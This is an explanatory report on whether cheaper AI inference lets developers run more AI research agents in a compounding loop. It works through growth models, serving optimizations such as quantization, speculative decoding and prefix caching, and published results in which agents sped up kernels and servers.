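# Cheaper inference and the number of AI research workers

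## How cheaper inference could mean more AI researchers

Inference means running a trained AI model, as opposed to training it. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now run their own models as research workers, which write code, launch experiments and look for ways to improve the next model. The number of workers a company can run at once depends on how many chips it has and how much computing each worker uses. If each worker needs half as much computing, the same chips can run twice as many. The larger workforce may then find the next way to reduce computing per worker sooner than the smaller one would have, and grow again. People who study AI progress disagree about whether this can go on for long without new chips or larger training runs.

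### Tokens, copies and research agents

The models in question are large language models, which read and write text as tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of one. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and practice problems through the model and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A single training run can last three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). After training, the parameters stay fixed, and each token the model reads or writes takes very little computing by comparison. Training compute is the computing used to create or further train a model, and inference compute is the computing used to run it afterwards. Researchers also need experiment compute to test ideas, for instance in small training runs.

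A trained model is a large file, so a developer can load it onto many chips and run it many times, each time on a different job. An AI research agent is a model running in a loop with tools, where it writes some code, runs it, reads the result and picks the next step. A copy is one running instance of such an agent. A developer can run a very large number of copies because training a model takes so much more computing than running it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the computing used to train one leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

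These agents already do a good part of the work. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

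### The loop in four steps

The proposed loop runs as follows, and different evidence bears on each step.

1. A serving optimization lowers the computing that each copy needs. A serving optimization is a change to software or number formats that gets more model output from the same chips. Engineers can measure this step directly, as tokens per chip. The price of a fixed level of ability bears on it too, though less cleanly, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept thinner margins.
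2. The developer uses the saving to run more copies on research. Here the evidence is what developers disclose about how they divide their computing. Nothing forces them to spend a saving this way.
3. The copies do research. Records of how much work agents complete, and tests that set agents against human researchers, bear on this step.
4. The research turns up the next optimization. Only cases in which agents themselves found an inference saving count here.

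Growth models tie the steps together, to work out whether one turn of the loop produces enough to pay for the next.

If human engineers double the output of every chip, the developer can run more AI copies, which may be very useful to it. But this is evidence for only the first step of the feedback loop, which is complete only when the extra copies contribute to the next doubling.

The loop has one practical advantage over other ways AI might speed up AI research, because it often doesn't require training a new model. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could hold back an AI-driven acceleration: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, some tasks are hard to automate, and some processes take time. Their main example of a slow process is the training run. A serving optimization often applies to a model that already exists, so the workforce can grow within days of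 the discovery, though the other three frictions remain.

### Counting the copies

The arithmetic of the second step fits on one line. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine an AI that can fully stand in for a human AI researcher and write:

copies = A × K / c

K is the amount of inference compute, c is the compute that one copy needs, and A is the quality of the algorithms. A acts as a multiplier on the hardware, so if A doubles, each chip does twice as much work.

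If a developer has 1,000,000 units of inference compute and reserves a fifth for research, it has 200,000 units for running AI researchers. With A at 1 and c at 10 units per copy, that is enough for 20,000 copies. An optimization that halves c to 5 units would raise the number to 40,000 without additional chips.

Whitfill and Wu instead hold c fixed and count all savings in A, so the same optimization doubles A from 1 to 2 and leaves c at 10. The answer is again 40,000. Halving c and also doubling A would count one saving twice and give 80,000. They leave out the research share for simplicity, but note that dividing c by that share puts it back (before the optimization, 10 divided by a fifth is 50, and 1,000,000 / 50 is 20,000).

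Total research labor in their model is the human staff plus the AI copies, so an optimization that doubles the number of copies adds much more labor once AI does most of the work. With 1,000 human researchers, the doubling in the example raises the total from 21,000 workers to 41,000, which is nearly twice as many. If the developer's agents together matched only 200 people, doubling them would raise the total from 1,200 to 1,400, a gain of a sixth.

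The quantity c has to cover a researcher-equivalent, meaning the amount of AI work that matches one human researcher's output on the same tasks, and that may take far more computing than one running program. Forethought considers the possibility that early systems match human experts only by "thinking" for thousands of seconds to produce what a person produces in one. Ten million running systems would then do the work of a few thousand people. In that case c would start out very large, and it would take efficiency gains to turn an impressive demonstration into a workforce. For a task that the model can't do at all, c is in effect infinite and cheaper tokens don't help. The full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's longer study of how fast AI might advance, describes the opposite case, in which an AI can do half of all cognitive tasks but there is only enough computing to run one copy. One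 copy could not replace all the people who do those tasks, so a developer needs both a capable AI and enough computing to run many copies of it.

### More copies or a better model

A developer that learns to do more with its chips can also use the gain for a larger training run and get a more capable model. OpenAI has done both. In Forethought's reading, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly provided similar performance at lower cost, while the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 brought new abilities. Developers were generally much more excited by new abilities, and they tend to use the most powerful model they have for their own work.

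The savings from cheaper inference may well be better spent on smarter AIs than on more copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a group of smarter AIs will often achieve far more than a group twice the size with the old ability. They mention Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess game against "the world", which he won even though four world-class players suggested moves for the other side and tens of thousands of participants analysed and voted. One chess game is thin evidence about research, which is much easier to split into parallel jobs than the choice of a move, but it is a reason not to judge a workforce by headcount alone. Savings can also buy each existing copy more time to reason, which leaves the number of copies unchanged.

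Chan and colleagues model cheaper inference and cheaper training separately. If all progress takes the form of cheaper inference, research labor grows in proportion to efficiency, so doubling efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers. If all progress takes the form of cheaper training, the models get better instead of more numerous. Research labor is then harder to measure, because it requires a judgment about how many researchers a better model is equivalent to. Chan and colleagues assume a proportional relationship here too, but call the assumption potentially questionable. But the existing estimates of the returns to AI research use training efficiency, and it is unknown whether research into inference efficiency has equal returns.

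Models of the loop often don't separate training efficiency from inference efficiency. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, a single variable, A, covers both. Some advances do improve both, since a better architecture can make a model cheaper to train and to run. But quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits, mainly makes a finished model cheaper to run. Representing it as a rise in A would also count it as an improvement in training.

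### One-time gains and compounding

If an optimization doubles the number of copies but the larger workforce never finds another worthwhile saving, research speeds up once and the workforce stays at its new size. The gains compound only if the added workers keep producing further improvements of similar size.

Most technologies that help their own makers give them only a one-time boost. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the photocopier as their example. The Xerox 914, released in 1959, saved researchers trips to the library, and presumably helped Xerox's staff develop the next photocopier a little faster. This was technically a feedback loop, but it died out almost at once.

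Forethought's toy model shows what separates the two outcomes. It leaves out improvements in ability, so it is unrealistic as a forecast but useful for isolating the effect of more copies. A fixed stock of hardware runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After a certain number of papers, efficiency doubles and the same hardware can run two researchers, then four after the next doubling. Each doubling takes more papers than the last because the easy ideas are found first, and the outcome depends on how many more. The table gives the two cases that Eth and Davidson work through, with the borderline case between them.

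| Papers needed for successive doublings | Researchers at work | Months per doubling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress slows down |
| 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress speeds up |

In all three rows, the workforce doubles with every doubling of efficiency, so a growing number of copies doesn't prove that progress is accelerating. In the top row, each doubling of efficiency takes 50% longer than the one before, even though the workforce keeps growing. Doublings come faster only if each one needs less than twice as much research as the one before. Economists express this condition as returns to research, r, greater than 1.

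The doublings in the bottom row must slow down at some point, because hardware can run only so fast and some problems can't be solved until others are. Otherwise, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, since the shrinking intervals add up to a finite total. The number of doublings before the slowdown is what matters, but the toy model can't be used to determine it.

### Where the idea came from

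Alan Turing and I. J. Good speculated about machines that design better machines in the 1950s and 1960s, but models that count those machines are much more recent. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) built an economic model in which the number of human-level AIs that the world can run is proportional to the product of spending on the computing that runs them, the computing that a dollar buys, and the quality of the software. Because AIs can do software research, they can improve the last factor, which increases the number of AIs available to do more research. Davidson thought it more likely than not that, once AI could do all cognitive work, software progress would keep accelerating until total AI output had grown by several orders of magnitude.

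The 2025 Forethought report uses a toy model in which hardware stays constant, AI researchers use all of it, and every efficiency gain goes into running more of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing in the same month, let hardware grow. They assume that the fraction of inference used for research stays roughly constant and that added capacity runs more copies instead of giving each copy more computing. With inference efficiency rising about tenfold a year and the stock of inference compute about 2.5-fold, the AI population could grow 25-fold a year.

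Only the tenfold part of that growth comes from cheaper inference per copy, and it is the less certain part. The estimate is based mainly on falling prices. MacAskill and Moorhouse also support it with a rule of thumb that doubling effective training compute (raw computing adjusted for better algorithms) roughly halves the cost of inference. But according to the derivation in their footnote, halving the cost takes a fourfold increase. At that rate, the tenfold yearly growth in effective training compute that they report would make inference only about three times cheaper each year, and the population would grow about eightfold. That is still very fast, but after three years the two population forecasts would differ by a factor of about thirty.

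The constant research share is also a simplification, and Davidson's earlier model doesn't assume it. In that model, once investors and governments "wake up" to AI's value, the fraction of the world's computing that runs AIs on software research rises quickly to a cap of about 20%. A rising share adds copies even if efficiency doesn't improve. For example, a developer that moves from 2% to 20% gets ten times as many copies. After it reaches the cap, any further growth on the same chips has to come from the optimizations.

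## How serving optimizations let one chip run more agents

A chip that runs a language model usually spends far more time fetching numbers from its memory than calculating with them. Most serving optimizations reduce this memory traffic or share it among more agents. A developer can use the savings to run more agents, make each agent faster, or do some of both.

### How a model reads its input and writes its output

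An agent's request to the model contains all the agent's working information, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its last commands. The model turns each token of this input into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by its share of the model's parameters, or weights. In a step called attention, each token also takes in information from the tokens before it. For this step, the layer computes two more lists for every token, a key and a value. The better a later token matches the key, the more of the value it takes in.

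After its last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The serving software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. The chip can process thousands of input tokens at once because the whole input already exists, but it has to generate output tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. Each agent needs its own cache, which grows with every token the agent reads or writes.

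### Why memory sets the pace

The chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new token an agent generates. Take a hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model that is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. It runs on an accelerator (a chip for AI calculations) that has 192 GB of memory, reads 8 TB per second and performs 2,000 trillion calculations per second. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the weights take up 140 GB, so reading them once takes 17.5 milliseconds. The calculations for one token, about two per weight, take only 0.07 milliseconds. If the chip served only one agent, its processors would be idle more than 99% of the time.

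Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts the two times into one formula, which holds for short texts:

time per step = max(size of weights / memory bandwidth, 2 × parameters × batch size / calculations per second)

The formula takes the larger of the two times because a chip can read and calculate simultaneously. Batch size is the number of agents that the chip serves together, each of which gets one token per step. A larger batch adds only to the calculation time, because the chip reads each weight once and applies it to every agent in the batch. On the example chip, the two times are equal at a batch of 250. Below that size, adding an agent takes almost no extra time, but above it, adding one slows every agent without making tokens cheaper.

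Long texts complicate this because the chip also has to read each agent's cache at every step, and the caches take up memory. If each cache takes 5 GB, the 52 GB left after loading the weights can hold caches for only 10 agents, so the chip runs out of memory while its processors are still mostly idle.

### From 10 agents to 31

Quantization relieves this shortage. With 4 bits per weight instead of 16, the example model takes up 35 GB instead of 140, which leaves 157 GB for caches, enough for 31 agents.

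| | 16-bit weights, 10 agents | 4-bit weights, 31 agents | 4-bit weights, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 140 GB | 35 GB | 35 GB |
| Caches | 50 GB | 155 GB | 50 GB |
| Data to read per step | 190 GB | 190 GB | 85 GB |
| Time per step | 24 ms | 24 ms | 11 ms |
| Tokens per second, each agent | 42 | 42 | 94 |
| Tokens per second, all agents | 421 | 1,305 | 941 |

A step takes the same time with 31 agents as with 10, because in both cases the chip reads 190 GB of weights and caches combined, nearly its whole memory. The calculations for 31 agents take about 2 milliseconds, far less than the reading time. Total output therefore roughly triples, and no agent slows down. A real chip would do somewhat worse, since it also has to process inputs and never reaches its full memory speed.

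The last column shows the other way to use the saving, which is to stay at 10 agents and run each more than twice as fast. The chip's total output is then lower than with 31 agents. Whether research benefits more from faster agents or more agents is a separate question.

A developer can get more speed by splitting the model over several chips, so that each reads only part of the weights. But the chips have to exchange results many times per token, and beyond a certain number of chips, these exchanges take more time than the splitting saves. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, the highest possible speed costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest setting, so the same chips would produce only about a third as many tokens.

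The example's 5 GB of cache per agent is modest. Suppose the model has 80 layers and each stores 2,048 numbers per token, at two bytes per number. Then 5 GB holds about 15,000 tokens. Coding agents often work with more than 100,000 tokens, which would take over 30 GB per agent. That is why newer models often store much less per token and developers spread large models over many chips.

### What quantization costs on long tasks

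A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. To use those 16 values well, the software divides the weights into small groups, often of 128, and stores a scale for each group. Engineers can compress a finished model this way without retraining it. Many methods use a sample of text, called the calibration data, to identify which rounding errors matter most. The cache can also be stored in fewer bits. If the caches in the example took half the space, 62 agents would fit beside the 4-bit weights.

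Moderate rounding does little harm on ordinary tests. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports no loss of accuracy at 8 bits, and a drop of at most 1% when either the weights or the cache is rounded to 4 bits. *MixKVQ* (2025) reports that existing methods of rounding the cache to 2 bits badly damage performance on complex reasoning.

But a quantized model can need more tokens to reach the same answers. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) compared the length of models' reasoning at 16, 4 and 3 bits. With GPTQ, a widely used quantization method, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters generated 4% more text at 4 bits than at 16 bits, and 19% more at 3 bits, averaged over six benchmarks. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the increases were 12% and 49%, and with some other methods it generated almost four times as much text at 3 bits. Much of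 the extra text repeated earlier steps. On one benchmark, a 4-bit model took 292 seconds, compared with 285 for the 16-bit original, even though the 4-bit model generated each token faster.

Lian and colleagues also ran a test with several rounds of tool calls. At 4 bits, the small model's accuracy fell only from 52% to 51%, but the model wrote 13% more reasoning. If the model on the example chip needed 13% more tokens per task, tripling its output would let it finish about 2.7 times as many tasks. At 3 bits, the small model's accuracy fell to 31%.

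An agent can also make more mistakes at lower precision while its score barely changes. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), Jang, Yang and colleagues tested agents on simulated customer service. One of the models, Gemma-4-31B, solved 66.7% of the telecom tasks at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 20% to 38%. The score held up because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per task. When Jang and colleagues counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap grew from 1 point to 17. This was the worst of ten combinations of model and task type, and the error rate rose significantly in only one other. A research agent can usually retry a failed command, but a mistake that ruins an overnight training run wastes much more time and compute.

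*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) found no significant loss of accuracy in coding agents at 4 bits. The models solved less than 15% of the problems at any precision, so the test could easily have missed a small loss. But the agents did work differently. At 16 bits, the smallest one solved 17 problems without running any code, while with one of the 4-bit methods it solved none that way. It made up for this by solving more problems after testing its code, which takes more steps.

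The longest tasks in these studies come from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark on which an agent averages about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes of work per task. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) compares quantized versions of the model Qwen3.8-27B and reports that a 4-bit version solves at least as many of these tasks as the 16-bit original. At lower precision, short tests become misleading. One 3-bit version scored 96.9% on competition mathematics, against 97.7% for the original, but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks. No previously published version at 3 bits or below solved more than 72% as many as the original.

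Kim's method closes this gap at precisions as low as 2.5 bits. Many methods calibrate on short pieces of web text, but Kim used recorded agent sessions and chose the rounding that best preserved the model's predictions for the tokens it had written itself. In a single attempt at 113 tasks, the original model solved 44, the 3-bit version 47 and the 2.5-bit version 46. Given the noise in a single attempt, these scores are too close to tell apart. The 2-bit version solved 33.

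Long tasks therefore no longer rule out going below 3 bits, at least for this model. But doing so would add few agents on the example chip. At 2.5 bits the weights would take up 22 GB instead of 35, and 34 agents would fit instead of 31. Further rounding of the weights can't repeat the gain from going from 16 bits to 4, because the caches now fill most of the memory and smaller weights don't shrink them.

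### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one reading of the weights. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses at once, in the same way that it processes an input. The software keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one and takes the next token from the large model. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) gives the expected number of tokens per check:

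expected tokens = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

Here k is the number of drafted tokens and a is the acceptance rate, the probability that the large model accepts a drafted token. The large model always supplies one token. A second requires one drafted token to be accepted, which has probability a, and a third requires two in a row, which has probability a². With a = 0.8 and k = 4, the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41, or 3.36 tokens. The formula assumes that every drafted token has the same chance of being accepted, which may not hold for real text.

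The draft model also takes time. *Sequoia* (2024) accounts for this by dividing the number of tokens by 1 + kc, where c is the draft model's time per token as a fraction of the large model's. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts c at about 12.5% for a 70-billion-parameter model with a small draft model, and about 37.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model. With these values, 3.36 tokens gives a speedup of 2.2 for the larger model and 1.3 for the smaller one.

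Speculative decoding mainly makes each copy faster. It uses slightly more memory because of the draft model. In theory it doesn't affect quality, because the large model verifies every token. Liu and colleagues found small differences in the output, but changing the batch size alone caused similar differences, and the texts didn't become consistently longer or shorter.

The benefit shrinks in large batches because they leave fewer processors idle to do the checks. With 31 agents on the example chip, checking five tokens for each takes about 11 milliseconds of calculation. The chip needs 24 milliseconds to read its memory anyway, so the checks add no time. If the agents work with short texts and need only 0.5 GB of cache each, 314 of them fit beside the 4-bit weights. Calculating one token for each then takes 22 milliseconds, and checking five for each takes 110. At 3.36 tokens every 110 milliseconds,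 each agent gets a token about every 33 milliseconds, which is slower than the one every 24 it would get without the checks.

Measured speedups from speculative decoding shrink in the same way as batches grow. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the speedup fell from 1.73 at a batch size of 1 to 1.21 at 128. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent and got a speedup of over 2.5 when the chip served one request at a time. In batches above 32, speculative decoding was slower than ordinary generation, partly because the large model rejected more than half of the drafted tokens. Wang and colleagues' own method drafts tokens by reusing phrases from the same stage of the agent's work. This lowered the rejection rate to 26% and kept generation faster than normal in large batches.

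Long contexts can preserve the benefit, as in the example with 31 agents, because the chip still has to read a large cache for every agent. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) found that the speedup grew with batch size for a model with 8 billion parameters but shrank for one with about 400 billion.

### Saving work on the input

Coding agents read far more than they write. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex. In a typical step, the model had about 119,000 tokens of earlier context, received 875 new tokens and wrote 214.

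Prefix caching keeps the KV cache from the previous step, so the model computes keys and values only for new tokens instead of processing the earlier context again at every step. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 95.7% of the input came from the cache. Without caching, the chips would have had to process about 23 times as many input tokens. The same processors can therefore serve more agents, and each agent gets its answer sooner. Quality doesn't suffer, because the cached keys and values are the same ones the model would have recomputed.

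Caching works only if the input begins exactly as before, because a change near the beginning invalidates the cache for everything after it. The chip still has to read the stored context while it generates output. At list prices, cached context made up 60% of the cost of the sessions, and output only 11%.

Stored caches compete for memory with the agents that are currently generating. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) reports that one coding agent got 91% of its input from the cache when few requests came in. As the load rose, the software began to delete the caches of agents that were waiting for tools, and the share fell below 4%. The model then had to process almost the entire context again after every tool call. A developer that puts too many agents on a chip can therefore lose much of the expected gain.

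Another technique runs input processing and generation on separate chips. Input processing keeps the processors busy, while generation mostly keeps the memory busy. If they share a chip, one agent's long input can delay the output of all the others. Such inputs are rare, but in Zhu and colleagues' data, steps that added at least 10,000 tokens accounted for over 70% of all new input. With separate chips, a developer can choose the best settings for each job. *The efficient frontier of LLM inference* (Kiely, 2026), an article from the inference company Baseten, therefore lists the technique among those that can improve speed and total output together. The technique doesn't change quality, but the chips have to send each other large caches.

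Faster kernels can help with all of this. A kernel is the low-level program that carries out an operation on the chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. A better kernel might combine several operations so intermediate results don't have to travel to memory and back. The developer can use the gain to run more copies or faster ones, and a correct kernel leaves quality essentially unchanged. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) credits kernel work, much of it by the model itself, with a 20% cut in serving costs. Kernels also determine how much of a theoretical saving a developer gets in practice. With 4-bit weights, the chip reads only a quarter as much weight data, but with the common kernel that Lian and colleagues tested, it generated only 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second.

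### Why the gains don't multiply

Multiplying the advertised gains overstates the combined speedup, because each technique speeds up only part of the work and the techniques draw on the same resources. Weights a quarter of the size and 3.36 tokens per check would multiply to a gain of more than 13 times. But for 10 agents on the example chip, the smaller weights make each step only 2.2 times as fast, because the chip still has to read 50 GB of caches.

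| Technique | Effect on the chip | Copies or speed | Quality on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batching | Uses idle processors, fills memory with caches | More copies, each somewhat slower | No loss |
| Quantization | Frees memory and reduces traffic | Either or both | Usually a small loss at 4 bits, often a large one below 3 |
| Speculative decoding | Uses idle processors | Faster copies | No loss in theory |
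| Prefix caching | Saves calculations, takes up memory | Both | No loss |
| Separate input processing | Lets each chip specialize | Both | No loss |
| Faster kernels | Waste less time and traffic | Either or both | No loss if correct |

Batching and speculative decoding both use processing capacity that would otherwise sit idle, so a developer that already runs large batches has little left for checking drafts. Quantization also makes speculative decoding less effective. *Speculative Decoding Meets Quantization* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how long a model with 8 billion parameters took to check a draft of 60 tokens. At 16 bits, the check took less than 1.2 times as long as generating one token. At 4 bits, it took 1.8 times as long, because the smaller weights had made generating a token faster and calculations now made up more of the total time. On a consumer graphics card,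 speculative decoding gave this 4-bit model no further speedup.

Engineers can recover some of the loss by adapting the techniques to each other. Zhang and colleagues added a medium-sized model that filters the drafts before the large model checks them, which made a 4-bit, 70-billion-parameter model run 2.8 times as fast. But each combination needs its own engineering work, and the total gain is still less than the product of the separate gains.

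### Agents that wait

Faster generation helps an agent only while it is generating. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, tools took up about 60% of the time between a developer's request and the agent's final response. Doubling the speed of generation would have shortened that time by only about a fifth, and even instant generation would have made the agents less than twice as fast.

Research agents often wait much longer, because their tools include training runs. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four Claude agents spent 104 hours improving a small language model, with eight chips for each agent's experiments. The agents spent 87% of the time waiting for jobs to finish and 3.6% reasoning. Their inference was 9% of the total cost of $11,800, so halving its price would have saved less than 5%. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that experiments took up 67% to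 83% of research agents' time. In a run described in *ComputeWise* (2026), the agent's tokens cost about $2, and the chips it reserved for experiments cost about $520.

A waiting agent doesn't generate tokens, so one chip can serve many more agents than are active at any moment. Zhou and colleagues' agents were working only about 9% of the time, so in principle eleven of them could share one place in the batch by taking turns. If a waiting agent's cache stays in the chip's memory, it takes up as much room as an active agent's, and if the software deletes it, the model has to process the whole context again. Many systems instead move the cache to cheaper memory outside the chip. But eleven agents would need eleven times as many chips for their experiments as one agent does, and cheaper inference doesn't provide those.

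Agents that run quick experiments have much more to gain. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an agent improved programs that play simple games, and a round of simulations took only 15 to 30 seconds. The agent's own work took up 41% of the time and most of the money. Many tests of a new kernel are similarly short, so agents that work on inference itself may be closer to this case than to the case with long training runs.

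## AI systems that find inference optimizations: experiments and production results

AI agents have found many ways to get more output from the same chips, and AI companies already use some of them. Published speedups range from about 1% to more than a thousandfold, mostly because they are measured on different things. Many apply to a single kernel, and making one kernel much faster may barely increase the server's total output. A developer can run more copies of a model on the same chips only if that total increases.

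### Speeding up one part

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early system of this kind. Users supply a program and an automatic test that scores any version. A language model proposes changes, the test scores them, and the model continues from a selection of earlier versions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve made an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, up to 32.5% faster. According to the University of Virginia course notes *Module: Coding Agents*, the system did this by changing compiler output, which people rarely edit.

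The 32.5% applies to the kernel alone. A standard formula gives the effect on a whole system:

speedup of the whole = 1 / (1 − p + p / s)

Here p is the part's share of the total time and s is the part's own speedup. If attention takes up 20% of a server's time, a kernel that is 32.5% faster makes the server about 5% faster. AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication kernel by 23%, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by only 1%. By the formula, that kernel accounted for about 5% of the training time.

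Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, applied an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve to mixture-of-experts models. These models split part of each layer into many "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. If too many tokens need experts on the same chip, the other chips have to wait, so the server sometimes rearranges the experts. DeepSeek's public program takes about 540 milliseconds to work out a new arrangement, and an unpublished one from a leading AI lab takes 19.6 milliseconds. The search took five hours, cost less than $10, and produced a program that takes 3.7 milliseconds. The search independently found the main technique used in the unpublished program. A follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), reports a program 13 times as fast as a proprietary baseline.

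But the new arrangements are no better balanced than the old ones, so the chips don't process tokens any faster between rearrangements. If a server paused once a minute to work out a new arrangement, saving 16 milliseconds each time would raise its output by about 0.03%. Cheng and colleagues tested the program in a 168-line simulator, not on a real server.

Amazon ran a much larger search in 2026. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes more than a thousand sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 working at once on SOL-ExecBench, an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 kernel problems taken from real models. The agents started from a definition of each operation in PyTorch, a common library for building models, and saw no reference kernels. In November 2026, their kernels ranked first on three public leaderboards. On the 209 problems those leaderboards cover, the kernels were on average 4.4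 times as fast as the benchmark's optimized PyTorch code. One was over 1,000 times as fast, and two were slower.

Qu and colleagues haven't yet put these kernels into a server. They expect a smaller gain when they do, because serving software already uses well-tuned kernels.

### Speeding up the whole server

In *Arbor* (Prakriya, Hou and colleagues, 2026), AMD's researchers tested changes on complete servers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a list of possible improvements, from kernels to scheduling. After each change, a separate program restarted the server, replayed traffic modeled on 393 real coding sessions, and checked the answers. The program kept the change only if the server got faster and the answers stayed correct.

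Across six models, the agents improved the balance between total output and speed per user by 40% to 193% over configurations that the chip vendor had already optimized. These figures are the best of several attempts on each model. In a more careful comparison on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one search method gained about 30% in each of four runs, which differed by only about one percentage point. This gain was in addition to those from 4-bit numbers and speculative decoding, two of the main techniques, which the server already used.

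Prakriya and colleagues also recorded cases where a faster kernel slowed the server or helped it less than predicted. One agent made a kernel twice as fast by skipping unneeded columns, and the kernel's output remained correct. But the server's total throughput fell by 38%, because the next kernel was designed for the wider layout and became much slower. In another case, a kernel that took up 13.5% of the time became 1.26 times as fast. The formula predicts a 2.9% gain in throughput, but the server gained 1.5%. As tokens came out faster, the scheduler put fewer requests in each batch, which offset part of the gain.

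*ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents eight hours to build an entire server, starting from a minimal one. The agents could not change the model or its number format. The score was the value of the tokens the server delivered on time, divided by the cost of the chips. For the final test, the researchers rebuilt each server and ran it for 30 minutes on traffic samples the agent had not seen.

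Eleven AI models each tried three setups with one or two chips. Of the 33 resulting servers, 22 passed the checks, and 13 beat the better of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving engines. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced the best result, a server for a small Gemma model that scored 4.87 times as high as vLLM. On the two larger models, the best servers scored 2.71 and 1.80 times as high as the baseline.

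A response that arrives slightly too late adds nothing to the score, so a modest speedup can raise the score a lot. The 4.87 figure therefore doesn't mean that a developer could run nearly five times as many copies. Zhong and colleagues also ran vLLM and SGLang at the load that produced the most output, including late responses, while the agents could choose the load that gave the best score. This difference may explain some of the gap.

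Earlier in 2026, agents in *InferenceBench* (Yeon, Rank and Andriushchenko, 2026) did worse than an automated search with the same budget, although they often knew the relevant techniques. In 169 of 180 runs, the agent settled on vLLM, and most agents spent the remaining time checking, repairing or rerunning it. By November, the best agents in ServerBench were writing servers that beat vLLM, but the two benchmarks differ too much to show how much agents had improved.

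### OpenAI's gains in production

In a July 2026 post, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, autonomously rewrote the kernels that serve OpenAI's models in production. Together with the model's other kernel work, this lowered total serving costs by 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol also designed and ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model for speculative decoding. It launched and monitored the training of new versions, and intervened when hardware failed or training became unstable. This work raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%.

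If each token costs 20% less, the same budget buys 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as many tokens. The better draft model gives at least 1.15 times as many. If the two gains are independent, they multiply to about 1.44, so a developer could run about 144 copies on the budget that previously ran 100.

But the gains may overlap. The 20% covers the whole cost of serving, while the 15% probably covers only the generation of output. If generation makes up half of the cost, the better draft model raises total capacity by only 7%, and the combined gain is a factor of 1.34. Faster kernels can also change how much time speculative decoding saves, because they change how long the large model takes to check a draft. OpenAI doesn't rule out that its 20% already includes some of the benefit from the draft model. If it includes all of it, the combined gain is a factor of 1.25.

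OpenAI also used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze production traffic for chips with too much or too little work, and to test new ways to distribute requests. OpenAI says better load balancing "dramatically reduced" costs but gives no figure. The model also searched for the best server settings for each kind of workload, which had been too many for engineers to tune systematically. With these optimizations, the total gain could exceed 1.44. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours its engineers spent on this work or how much they would have achieved without the model.

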